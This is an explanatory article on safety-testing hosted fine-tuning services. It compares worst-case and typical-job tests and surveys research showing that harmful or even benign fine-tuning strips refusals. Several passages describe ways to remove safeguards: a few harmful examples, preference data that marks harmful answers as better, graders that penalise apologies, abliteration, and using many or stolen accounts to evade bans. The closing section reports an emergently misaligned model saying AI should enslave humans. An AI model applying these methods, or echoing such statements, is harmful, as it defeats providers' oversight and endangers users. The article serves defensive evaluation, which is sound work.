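# Testing hosted fine-tuning: the worst modification a customer could make, or the jobs customers usually run

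## What can a customer change, and what are the two ways to test it?

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained AI model on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. A law firm might fine-tune a general chatbot on a few hundred of its own case summaries so that it writes new ones in the house style. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Developers of closed models don't publish the weights, but some sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads data, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model over the internet without receiving a copy.

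*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing safety measures in fine-tuning, describes the order of events that creates the safety problem. The provider first puts a raw language model through an expensive stage of training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It then runs a second, much lighter round of training on the customer's data, which usually adjusts only a small add-on to the model (an adapter) and leaves most of the weights unchanged. Nobody repeats the first stage afterwards, so the provider is implicitly assuming that the model will still refuse harmful requests. A malicious customer can try to remove the refusals through training, and harmless data can weaken them by accident.

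To check that assumption, a provider has to choose which jobs to test. A job is one training run, defined by its base model, training method, dataset and settings. A worst-case test looks for the most harmful model that any permitted job can produce. A typical-job test measures safety over a sample of jobs similar to those customers run. Both tests are reasonable, and the same service can pass one and fail the other.

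### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by imitation. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. It suits jobs such as classification, translation and writing in a fixed format. One person can write ten examples in an afternoon, which is enough to meet the minimum file size in OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. According to the guide, improvements tend to show at 50 to 100 examples.

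In preference-based fine-tuning, each example holds a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Providers sell a version called direct preference optimization (DPO), which, Microsoft explains, doesn't need a separate reward model to predict which answers people like. A setting called beta controls how far the new model may drift from its old behaviour. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* lists a range of 0 to 2, where lower values put more weight on the new preferences. Microsoft recommends the method for, among other things, making answers safer. But the customer marks the answers, and one who marked the harmful answer as better in every pair would be training the model to favour harmful answers.

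For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores the model's answers. The model needs no example answers to copy. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, adjusts the model's weights to favour high-scoring answers, and repeats the process. The grader may be a check for an exact string, a measure of text similarity, a Python script, another model's judgement, or a formula that combines several of these. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that if the model never succeeds at a task, the method has nothing to reinforce. The grader complicates safety testing because it may contain the customer's goal when the data file does not, so a provider that reads only the file can miss the job's purpose.

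### What the customer controls

A customer can choose the training data, the tuning method and, from a few options, the base model. OpenAI's guides list GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised and preference tuning, and only the reasoning model o4-mini for reinforcement tuning.

The customer can also set hyperparameters, the settings of a training run that the model does not learn from data. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the technical reference for submitting a job, the customer can choose between 1 and 50 epochs (full passes through the dataset) and a batch size between 1 and 256 (the number of examples the model processes between weight updates). The customer can also scale the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by a multiplier that must be above zero and has no stated maximum. All of these settings can be left on automatic. Whole-number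 epochs and batch sizes alone make 12,800 combinations for a single file, without counting different learning rates.

The base model may also be one that the customer has already tuned. In some cases, OpenAI recommends supervised tuning on some of the preferred answers, followed by preference tuning. Chaining jobs matters for testing because the limits apply to each job separately. Two jobs in a row at the maximum of 50 epochs train the model on the same file 100 times. Customers could not chain supervised and reinforcement tuning, because no model appears in both of the guides' lists for those methods. For example, they could not tune o4-mini on examples and then with a grader.

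What the customer cannot do is edit the weights directly, replace the training algorithm, or take the model home.

### One job, from upload to use

Suppose the law firm has 200 good summaries. It puts them in a text file, one example to a line, uploads the file and creates a job, choosing GPT-4.1 mini, supervised tuning and three epochs. The platform validates the file, queues the job and runs it, showing the model each summary three times. At the end of each epoch it saves a checkpoint, which is a full, usable copy of the model at that point. If the job passes OpenAI's safety check, the firm can then send requests to its new model by name, as it would to any other OpenAI model.

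OpenAI could have run tests before the firm became a customer. Before opening a service, a provider can run its own fine-tuning jobs on the base model, under the limits it plans to publish, and examine the results. Because the provider picks the jobs, it has to choose between testing the worst case and testing typical jobs. Once customers arrive, each check covers only the job a customer has submitted.

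The next opportunity comes when the data arrives. For reinforcement jobs, OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files, starting when the customer launches a job, not when the file is uploaded. A training file may hold up to 50,000 examples, and larger files take longer to screen. Once a file has cleared, the customer can reuse it without further delay in many jobs with quite different settings, so screening the file does not clear every model that might be trained on it.

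The provider can test the model again when training ends. OpenAI rates the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors, and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has its own threshold for failed answers. If the model exceeds any of these thresholds, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The categories cover kinds of content and don't measure whether tuning has made the model more capable at something dangerous, which would need a different test.

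A single fine-tuning job can leave the customer with several usable models, so a tester who scores only the last one misses the others. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs of a supervised job, and the customer may prefer an earlier one if the model later began to memorise the data. For a reinforcement job, OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints that scored highest on the customer's own grader. The customer can also pause a reinforcement job, which produces a snapshot that goes through the normal safety screening before use.

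A tuned model still runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect requests and answers as they pass and can switch the model off, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

### The two tests, written out

Call the set of permitted jobs A. For OpenAI's service A contains every acceptable file combined with every base model, method and setting on the menu, chains included. For each job a in A, let h(a) be its harm score: a number that rates the finished model, such as the share of harmful requests it answers. Let D be the distribution of real jobs, so that D(a) is the fraction of all the jobs customers run that are job a. The worst-case test aims at

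W = max h(a), over all a in A,

and the typical-job test aims at

T = Σ D(a) × h(a), summed over all a in A.

T is the average harm score of a job drawn at random from D, the distribution of jobs customers run. W does not depend on D, so a job nobody has ever run counts as much as one customers run every day. If customers start running different jobs, T changes but W does not. If the provider lowers the maximum number of epochs, W may fall even though hardly any customers notice.

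The tail quantile, Q(p), lies between the two. It is the smallest score t such that at least a fraction p of real jobs have h(a) ≤ t. At p = 0.99, for example, no more than one real job in a hundred scores above Q(p). Raising p moves the measure toward rarer, higher-scoring jobs, but it may not reach W even at the highest p, because Q covers only jobs with some weight under D, and customers may never have run some permitted jobs.

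A tester can estimate T from a fair sample of jobs, with an ordinary margin of error, provided the sample resembles D. W is harder to estimate. Apart from scoring errors, the worst job a search finds gives only a lower bound on W, since a better search might find a worse one.

All three depend on h, and testers do not agree on it. Hossain and colleagues use two versions. One counts any answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack. This takes little compute but is crude, because a well-behaved model sometimes answers a harmful prompt harmlessly without using any of the keywords, so the score can be above zero before any attack. In the other, a language model rates answers to 150 prompts from each of two collections on a scale of 1 to 5 against a usage policy, and the toolkit averages the ratings. Neither version distinguishes a model that often gives mildly bad advice from one that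 on rare occasions gives useful help with something catastrophic.

There is also no agreed D. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 24 defences against harmful tuning, published over about a year, and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. Their own benchmark trains on seven ordinary tasks, such as news classification, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, each at three levels: clean, with 5% harmful examples mixed in, and with 30%. This is a sensible way to compare defences, but it estimates neither T nor W. The seven tasks have no established link to the mix of jobs on a real platform, and 30% is a fixed recipe, whereas a worst-case test would search for the recipe that does the most damage.

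D as defined here counts each real job once, so a tuned model that answers a million requests a day has the same weight as one its owner tried twice and forgot. A provider who cares about harm per request should weight each job by its traffic instead, which can change T a good deal.

### Ten jobs, two services

The two tests can give different results, as an invented example shows. Two services permit the same ten jobs and have the same mix of customers. Service X has a base model that reliably refuses harmful requests, but the service allows very aggressive training. Service Y has a base model that refuses less reliably, but the service tightly limits how far training can change it. The harm score is the percentage of harmful requests that the tuned model answers.

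| Job | Share of real jobs | Harm score, X | Harm score, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support replies | 25% | 2 | 6 |
| Product classification | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| Contract summaries | 15% | 2 | 7 |
| Data extraction | 12% | 1 | 5 |
| Translation | 10% | 2 | 6 |
| Code completion | 8% | 3 | 8 |
| Marketing copy | 6% | 4 | 9 |
| Role-play character | 2% | 10 | 14 |
| Assistant trained never to hedge | 1.9% | 20 | 18 |
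| Dataset built to remove refusals | 0.1% | 95 | 30 |

Multiplying each score by its share and adding the results gives T = 2.5 for X and 6.6 for Y, so X is much safer on the typical-job test. On the worst-case test, X scores 95 and Y scores 30, so Y is safer.

The hostile job in the last row contributes less than 0.1 of a point to X's average. If X stopped that job, its average would fall from about 2.5 to about 2.4, and someone who watched only the average would conclude that the fix had done almost nothing. The averages of X and Y would not cross until hostile jobs made up roughly 6% of the total, with the increase replacing customer support jobs.

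Someone has to choose p, and in this example that choice determines whether X or Y wins. At 0.95, X scores 4 and Y scores 9, so X wins. At 0.99, X scores 20 and Y scores 18, so Y is slightly ahead. Anywhere above 0.999, the quantile falls on the hostile job and agrees with the worst case.

With only ten rows, both tests look better than they would in practice, because a tester can run all ten jobs. A real provider has at least the 12,800 combinations of settings above for every possible file.

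### Who still sells it

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is the natural example because its limits are public and specific, but OpenAI is closing it. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs.

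Tuned models run until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model tuned from one of them in the first days of that month will have less than two weeks of ordinary use, although OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date. Reinforcement tuning already seems to be unavailable. The guide offered only o4-mini as a base model for that method, and the August 2026 version of OpenAI's schedule, *Deprecations*, listed 23 October as the shutdown date for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

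Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud platform, has been moving the other way. In February 2026 davevoutila (2026), in the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, told current customers, numbered there in the hundreds, that they could keep training those two models on the platform. By May Microsoft listed supervised tuning for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, preference tuning for most of them, and reinforcement tuning for o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview. At the end of May it moved reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 to what it calls "gated GA", a general release with restricted access. These options have probably changed since. In June Microsoft gave 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 family, and unless it extended that date, as it had for GPT-4o, much of the May list is no longer available.

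Amazon, Google, Mistral and Thinking Machines have also sold tuning services, and the same two tests apply to any provider that keeps the weights.

The way OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service separates A from D in practice. Barring new customers doesn't change the limits on data and settings, so the worst permitted job on a given base model is as bad in December as it was in April. It does change the mix of jobs, because only organisations with a tuned model in recent use remain, and a stranger can no longer open an account to attack the service. This doesn't affect the result of the worst-case test, but it may count as an improvement on the typical-job test, by an amount that depends on how many of the departed customers meant harm.

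## Whose behaviour should the test imitate?

Anyone who tests a fine-tuning service has to imitate a customer, and the result depends on which customer they choose. A law firm runs one or two jobs, while someone who wants help writing malware may run a hundred and keep the most harmful model. The worst-case score W is based on a customer who could try every permitted job. Nobody can do that, so a tester has to decide how much effort to imitate.

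Company policies give little guidance on which attacker to imitate. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies as of April 2026. The developer Magic was unusually concrete, describing a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang proposes rating every attacker on six scales: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to over six months.

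### Five kinds of customer

The ordinary customer has harmless data and wants a model that does a job well. A law firm, for example, doesn't need to know about machine learning. It will probably spend less than $1,000, run a few fine-tuning jobs and pick the model that writes the best summaries. The firm has no bad intent to deter, so preventing harm would require a test of the finished model, or at least a warning. In a Stanford policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that tunes a model for a schoolchildren's app without realising that this has also removed safety measures.

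A careless customer has the same goal and budget but worse data, such as old chat logs full of abuse, or answers bought from strangers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, point out that organisations often crowdsource their training examples, and that vetting them is hard enough that an outsider can slip in malicious ones. The outsider needs no account with the provider, and banning the customer would punish the victim. Screening the file catches crude cases, but both screening and a standard set of test questions may miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a request contains a particular pattern.

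The curious customer wants to see whether the refusals can be removed, or is tired of being lectured by a chatbot, and has no further plan. They follow a published recipe for an evening, spend very little and give up after a few failures. Blocking the job would probably be enough to stop them. People like this seem to be common among those who modify open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted at least 1,055 producers of models with the refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and 61% of them had published only one.

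The determined malicious customer has a use in mind, such as fraud or malware. Zhang summarises five attacker tiers drawn up by the research organisation RAND, and the second fits this customer fairly well. It describes one individual who is competent in information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000. Henderson and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with a job that cost less than $0.20, so $10,000 would have paid for 50,000 such jobs. This customer is therefore limited less by money than by how many jobs the provider lets through before it notices.

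The most capable attacker is a well-funded group, perhaps a state programme, with specialists, months to spare and a budget in the millions. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated roughly this kind of attacker at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Job prices would not deter such a group. Identity checks and a narrow choice of training methods might stop it from using the service, but it has other options. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it, and that the wider effort ran AI models on its own machines.

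A tester shouldn't read this ladder as a ranking by technical skill. Zhang puts supervised fine-tuning in the fourth of five skill tiers because it changes a model's weights, but on a hosted service the customer only has to upload a file. Skill may also be a poor guide to harm. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and found that technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other components of the risk score.

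### Removing refusals and adding capability

A malicious customer may want either of two things from training, and Wallace and colleagues treat them separately.

Anti-refusal training gets a model to do harmful things that it already knows how to do but refuses. Ten examples can be enough. The tester sends harmful requests, counts how many the model answers, and checks that the answers are still competent, since clumsy training can damage a model. Wallace and colleagues trained a helpful-only model (one that refuses almost nothing), and it kept its scores on GPQA, a difficult science test. Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge, so a provider can estimate the harm in advance by studying a helpful-only version of its own base model, without guessing which dataset the customer will use.

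Capability training tries to make the model better at something dangerous, such as fixing failed laboratory procedures or breaking into networks. It requires good data on the subject, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. A tester learns little about this kind of training by counting refusals, because a model could keep refusing every harmful request in the test while its laboratory skills improved. The training data could also look innocent, since general science and security skills carry over to harmful uses. The tester needs tasks with checkable answers, and should compare the tuned model with its base model and with human experts.

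The tester also has to remove the model's refusals before measuring capability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure its knowledge.

The training method probably matters more for adding capability than for removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and found in a brief trial that supervised tuning did little to improve cybersecurity skills. If that holds for other models, a customer who can only upload example answers can remove refusals much more easily than add capability. A provider that sells only supervised tuning could then reasonably spend most of its worst-case testing effort on refusals.

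### The customer and the downloader

Someone who has downloaded open weights can pursue the same two goals with fewer obstacles. Li and colleagues sort attackers by access. A malicious customer of a hosted service has very little, limited to uploading data and observing the model's output. Someone with the weights can read and edit them, and doesn't need to train the model. A technique called abliteration finds the internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. In November 2025 people began using Heretic, a tool that performs abliteration with a single command. According to 10a Labs, the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month before Heretic's release to about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic needs the weights, so a customer can't run it on a hosted model.

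Developers of open models also cannot tell when a downloader tunes one for harm, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They cannot undo the result either. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each uncensored model 2.4 times on average, so copies survive when a site deletes the original. No such copies remain when a provider switches off a hosted model.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what a ban is worth. Suppose each hostile job has a probability q = 2% of getting past the provider's checks with the harm intact. An attacker with k free attempts succeeds at least once with probability

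1 − (1 − q)^k,

which is about 10% for 5 attempts and 87% for 100. Zhang raises a similar problem for capability tests, asking whether 5 or 100 tries better reflects an attacker's time and money. Now suppose that after each failed job the provider bans the account with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

q / (q + (1 − q)b).

With b = 50% this comes to about 4%, regardless of the attacker's budget. With ten accounts it rises to 33%. Both formulas treat attempts as independent, but a real attacker would learn from failures and succeed more often.

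The number of accounts therefore matters a great deal, and attackers can steal accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took an AI access key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack others. If a stolen key allowed its holder to create tuning jobs, an attacker could also use it to get into a service that no longer accepts new customers.

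Someone who downloads one of the largest open models needs expensive hardware and expertise to tune it, whereas a hosted service supplies both for the price of a job. How much this helps an attacker depends on which models the service offers for tuning. The models in OpenAI's tuning guides, such as GPT-4.1, date from April 2025. Zhang reports that an open-weight model released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2025 outscored even GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4.1, on many reasoning benchmarks. A group that wants dangerous capability therefore has little reason to tune GPT-4.1, but it would have much more reason if a provider offered tuning on a model stronger than any available to download.

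### Does fine-tuning make a closed model as risky as an open one?

Henderson and colleagues argue that closed models with fine-tuning are "much closer" to open models in risk, and elsewhere in their brief they go further and write of "the same risks". They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat directly, on ten harmful examples each, and both models then answered most harmful requests. They also weakened the safeguards with 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. They concluded that removing the safeguards was as easy and cheap on closed models as on open ones. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses the same experiments to argue that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place.

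The experiments support the claim about ease and cost, at least for the defences of the time. They don't support the claim of "the same risks", which would also require the attacker to escape notice and keep both the account and the model. Henderson and colleagues partly concede this, writing that closed models may be easier to protect in future, though perhaps only if companies inspect all their customers' data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, contradicts the claim about ease, saying that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models.

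Gomes's own case against restriction also depends on the difference in oversight. Gomes warns that restriction pushes people from services that someone can partly audit to places where hardly anyone is watching, which is a loss only if the hosted services were safer to begin with.

The Stanford result gives testers good reason to assume that a hostile job that gets past the checks will remove a hosted model's refusals about as thoroughly as an open model's. It does little to justify giving the simulated customer unlimited private attempts.

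### How often do malicious jobs occur?

No provider appears to have published the share of its fine-tuning jobs that are malicious. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* stated that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. Even if only one in a thousand of those jobs was malicious, to take a guessed rate, there would have been a few hundred.

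Threat reports don't show what fraction of all customers mean harm, let alone what fraction of fine-tuning customers do. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel. OpenAI's February report covers scams and influence campaigns, mostly by people prompting ready-made models. Guru and colleagues studied only the banned accounts with evidence detailed enough to analyse. They found that the share of these accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study year, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

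The nearest thing to a rate of malicious fine-tuning comes from open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 1.7%. This is a weak guide to hosted jobs, where customers know that the provider may be watching. Someone planning a crime also has good reason not to publish the model, which would make the figure too low. But many people who publish uncensored models mean no harm, which would make it too high. 10a Labs, for example, classed 25% of 1,643 applications that use such models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

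A test based on typical jobs has to include hostile jobs at a guessed frequency or leave them out, and testers should state their choice next to the result. Providers could narrow the range of guesses by publishing how many jobs their checks block and how many of those they judge to be deliberately hostile, which would at least give a rough minimum for the frequency.

### A test for each customer

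The resources and job counts below are rough estimates, since there is no public survey of who uses these services.

| Customer | Money and time | Jobs tried | What would prevent the harm | Test that represents them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless data | Under $1,000, days | A few | A check of the finished model, or a warning | Typical-job test on clean data, scoring refusals |
| Careless, flawed data | Under $1,000, days | A few | Screening the file, plus a check of the finished model | Typical-job test with realistic flaws left in the data, some of them planted by outsiders |
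| Curious | Under $100, an evening | Up to about ten | One blocked job | Published attack recipes, with a handful of tries |
| Determined and malicious | Up to $10,000, weeks | Hundreds, unless banned | Early detection, and control over new and stolen accounts | Worst-case search for lost refusals, with the provider's checks switched on and a fixed number of accounts |
| Well-funded group | Over $1 million, months | As many as it needs | Identity checks, a narrow choice of methods, or a better open model elsewhere | Worst-case search for added capability, with expert data, every permitted method and the refusals removed first |

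## What do ordinary fine-tuning jobs do to a model's safety?

Most customers of a fine-tuning service probably have harmless data and don't want to weaken the model's refusals. Testing typical jobs is worthwhile only if these customers can weaken refusals by accident, and researchers have known since 2023 that they can. It is much less clear how often this happens, because the damage varies greatly with the kind of data and providers have not published what their customers upload.

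### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, published soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on harmless public data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where they could change only the number of epochs. They also fine-tuned all the weights of Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, following Meta's official recipe.

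Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, are collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about images, and the team used it only with Llama. After one epoch of training, the team sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

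| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own standing instructions to the model. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. But a customer who meant no harm could still have ended up with a model that gave the worst kind of answer to nearly a third of harmful requests.

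Fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, so a test with few questions on those subjects would have underestimated the loss of safety. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

### Newer models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight open chat models on harmless data, with repeated runs, to produce 138 tuned models. Three of their datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and the programming collection Code-Alpaca, contain general requests and answers. The other two each cover a single task, school mathematics problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA.

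Most of the loss of safety came from the general datasets. The main experiment covered seven models, with three adapter-trained versions of each model per dataset. Training on Alpaca raised the share of harmful requests answered by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 versions, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median increases were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Training on the single-task datasets changed the share by only a few points in nearly every model. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics training raised it by 23 to 35 points.

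The amount of data and the training method matter too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The two teams used different harmful requests, so only the rough sizes of their results are comparable.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests answered | Team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | Guo and colleagues |
| 100 Alpaca examples, adapter only | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
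| 5,000 Alpaca examples, adapter only | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| None | 0.7% | Cao and colleagues |
| 1,600 single-task examples, adapter only | 0.3–1.4% | Cao and colleagues |
| 1,600 general examples, adapter only | 34–59% | Cao and colleagues |

Hosted jobs usually train only an adapter, so the 75.4% figure, though startling for 100 harmless examples, is a poor guide to them. The model behind that figure also dropped from 69% to 55% on a broad knowledge test, and a customer might well have noticed and discarded it. The adapter version still scored 68%.

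These results suggest that the law firm's fine-tuning job would do little harm to the model's safety, because the file has only 200 contract summaries, it teaches one task, and the provider would probably train an adapter. However, none of these researchers trained on contract summaries, and the finding about single-task data is uncertain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after adapter training on the same school mathematics problems in two models, one of which was again Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in training settings or scoring may explain the conflict.

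There is less evidence from closed models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. The version tuned on the Dolly dataset sometimes produced abuse they had never seen from the original, including "I'm going to kill you if you vote in the election." It still refused more often than the open models in the same study, so someone who only counted refusals could have missed the abuse.

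### Is reinforcement tuning safer?

Reinforcement fine-tuning may do less accidental damage to safety than supervised fine-tuning on examples. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics and code, using rewards that a program could check. On five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 3 points after reinforcement fine-tuning but rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

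Their theoretical argument starts from the effect of the reward. Suppose the original model follows a line of reasoning r with probability p(r), and that line earns the reward with probability g(r). Ideal training changes the probability to

p*(r) = p(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z,

where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Successful lines become more common. If a line's success has nothing to do with its safety, this reweighting leaves average safety where it was. That seems plausible for arithmetic. A customer whose grader took off marks for every apology would break the assumption, because refusals often contain one.

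The experimental comparison is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The supervised models were two public reasoning models that other teams had built with their own data, so the data differed as well as the method. Some of the reinforcement runs also started from models that had little safety to lose, including one that already gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest test set.

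The paper's fairest comparison is between models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that does refuse harmful requests. On the largest test set, the original model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. Reinforcement training on mathematics raised this to 15.7%, while the rates for the two supervised models were 27.5% and 50.3%. On the four smaller sets, the reinforcement-trained model's rate barely changed from the original's. Reinforcement tuning appears to weaken safety less here, but a provider shouldn't assume that it has no effect.

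### How can harmless data weaken refusals?

Forgetting is the simplest explanation. A customer's file contains no harmful requests, and so no refusals. Each update moves the weights slightly towards the new task, including some weights that helped the model refuse, and nothing in the data moves them back. After enough updates, the old behaviour fades. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause. They also suggested that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, so training a model to be helpful makes it less harmless.

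Tuned models whose refusals have weakened still mostly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, so forgetting doesn't fully explain why they refuse less. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They fitted probes on each original model to separate the two kinds of request, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes worked about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation shrank by about 16% in the models whose refusals had weakened.

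Guo and colleagues found that the damage to refusals was easy to repair, which is also evidence against wholesale forgetting. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after the 100-example job, and 50 were enough after a job with 5,000 examples. General knowledge held up less well than the ability to refuse. When they retrained all the weights on 5,000 examples, the knowledge score fell to 28%, which does seem like forgetting.

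A second explanation is that fine-tuning changes the first words of the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with a numbered list usually goes on to help. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that safety training acts mainly on these early tokens. Fine-tuning on data like Alpaca then trains the model to start every answer by complying with the request. Refusals can disappear without the model learning anything about harm, because a helpful opening only has to become more likely than a refusing one.

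Guo and colleagues measured this contest directly. At the point where the model chooses its first token, they computed

m = (score of the likeliest refusing token) − (score of the likeliest complying token).

After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the model still gave refusing tokens high scores, but it now scored complying tokens higher. The researchers then copied the original model's final-layer activity, at the point where it scores these tokens, into the tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the refusing tokens' original lead.

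They also made tuned models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, this cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another, it only cut them from 85.7% to 34.9%, so that model often apologised and then helped anyway. The opening words strongly affect whether a model gives a harmful answer, but they aren't the only factor.

This explanation would fit the difference between general and single-task data. Training on worked sums teaches a model how to begin a sum, which may have little effect on how it begins an answer about robbing a bank. Cao and colleagues found that the probe's reading just before the answer changed most in the models that had lost most of their refusals, but they don't claim the change caused the loss.

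The third explanation is that some harmless examples change the model's weights in much the same way as harmful ones. A list of steps for baking bread might push the weights in nearly the same direction as a list of steps for making a weapon, because both train the model to give a direct, numbered answer. Fine-tuning on many such examples would then act like a weaker version of an attack. Earlier teams had ranked harmless examples by this similarity and found that the top-ranked ones did unusual damage to the model's safety.

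Guo and colleagues instead trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked lowest. The tuned Llama model answered 52.7% of harmful requests with one ranking method and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% after training on a random 100. Similarity therefore makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. A provider that screened out the riskiest-looking harmless examples would still have a problem, at least when training changes all the weights.

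### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause accidental damage that has little to do with refusals. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code had made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account.

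Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial exchanges in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant replied with code containing a security flaw it didn't mention. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged about 20% of the answers to be misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When the researchers tuned the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

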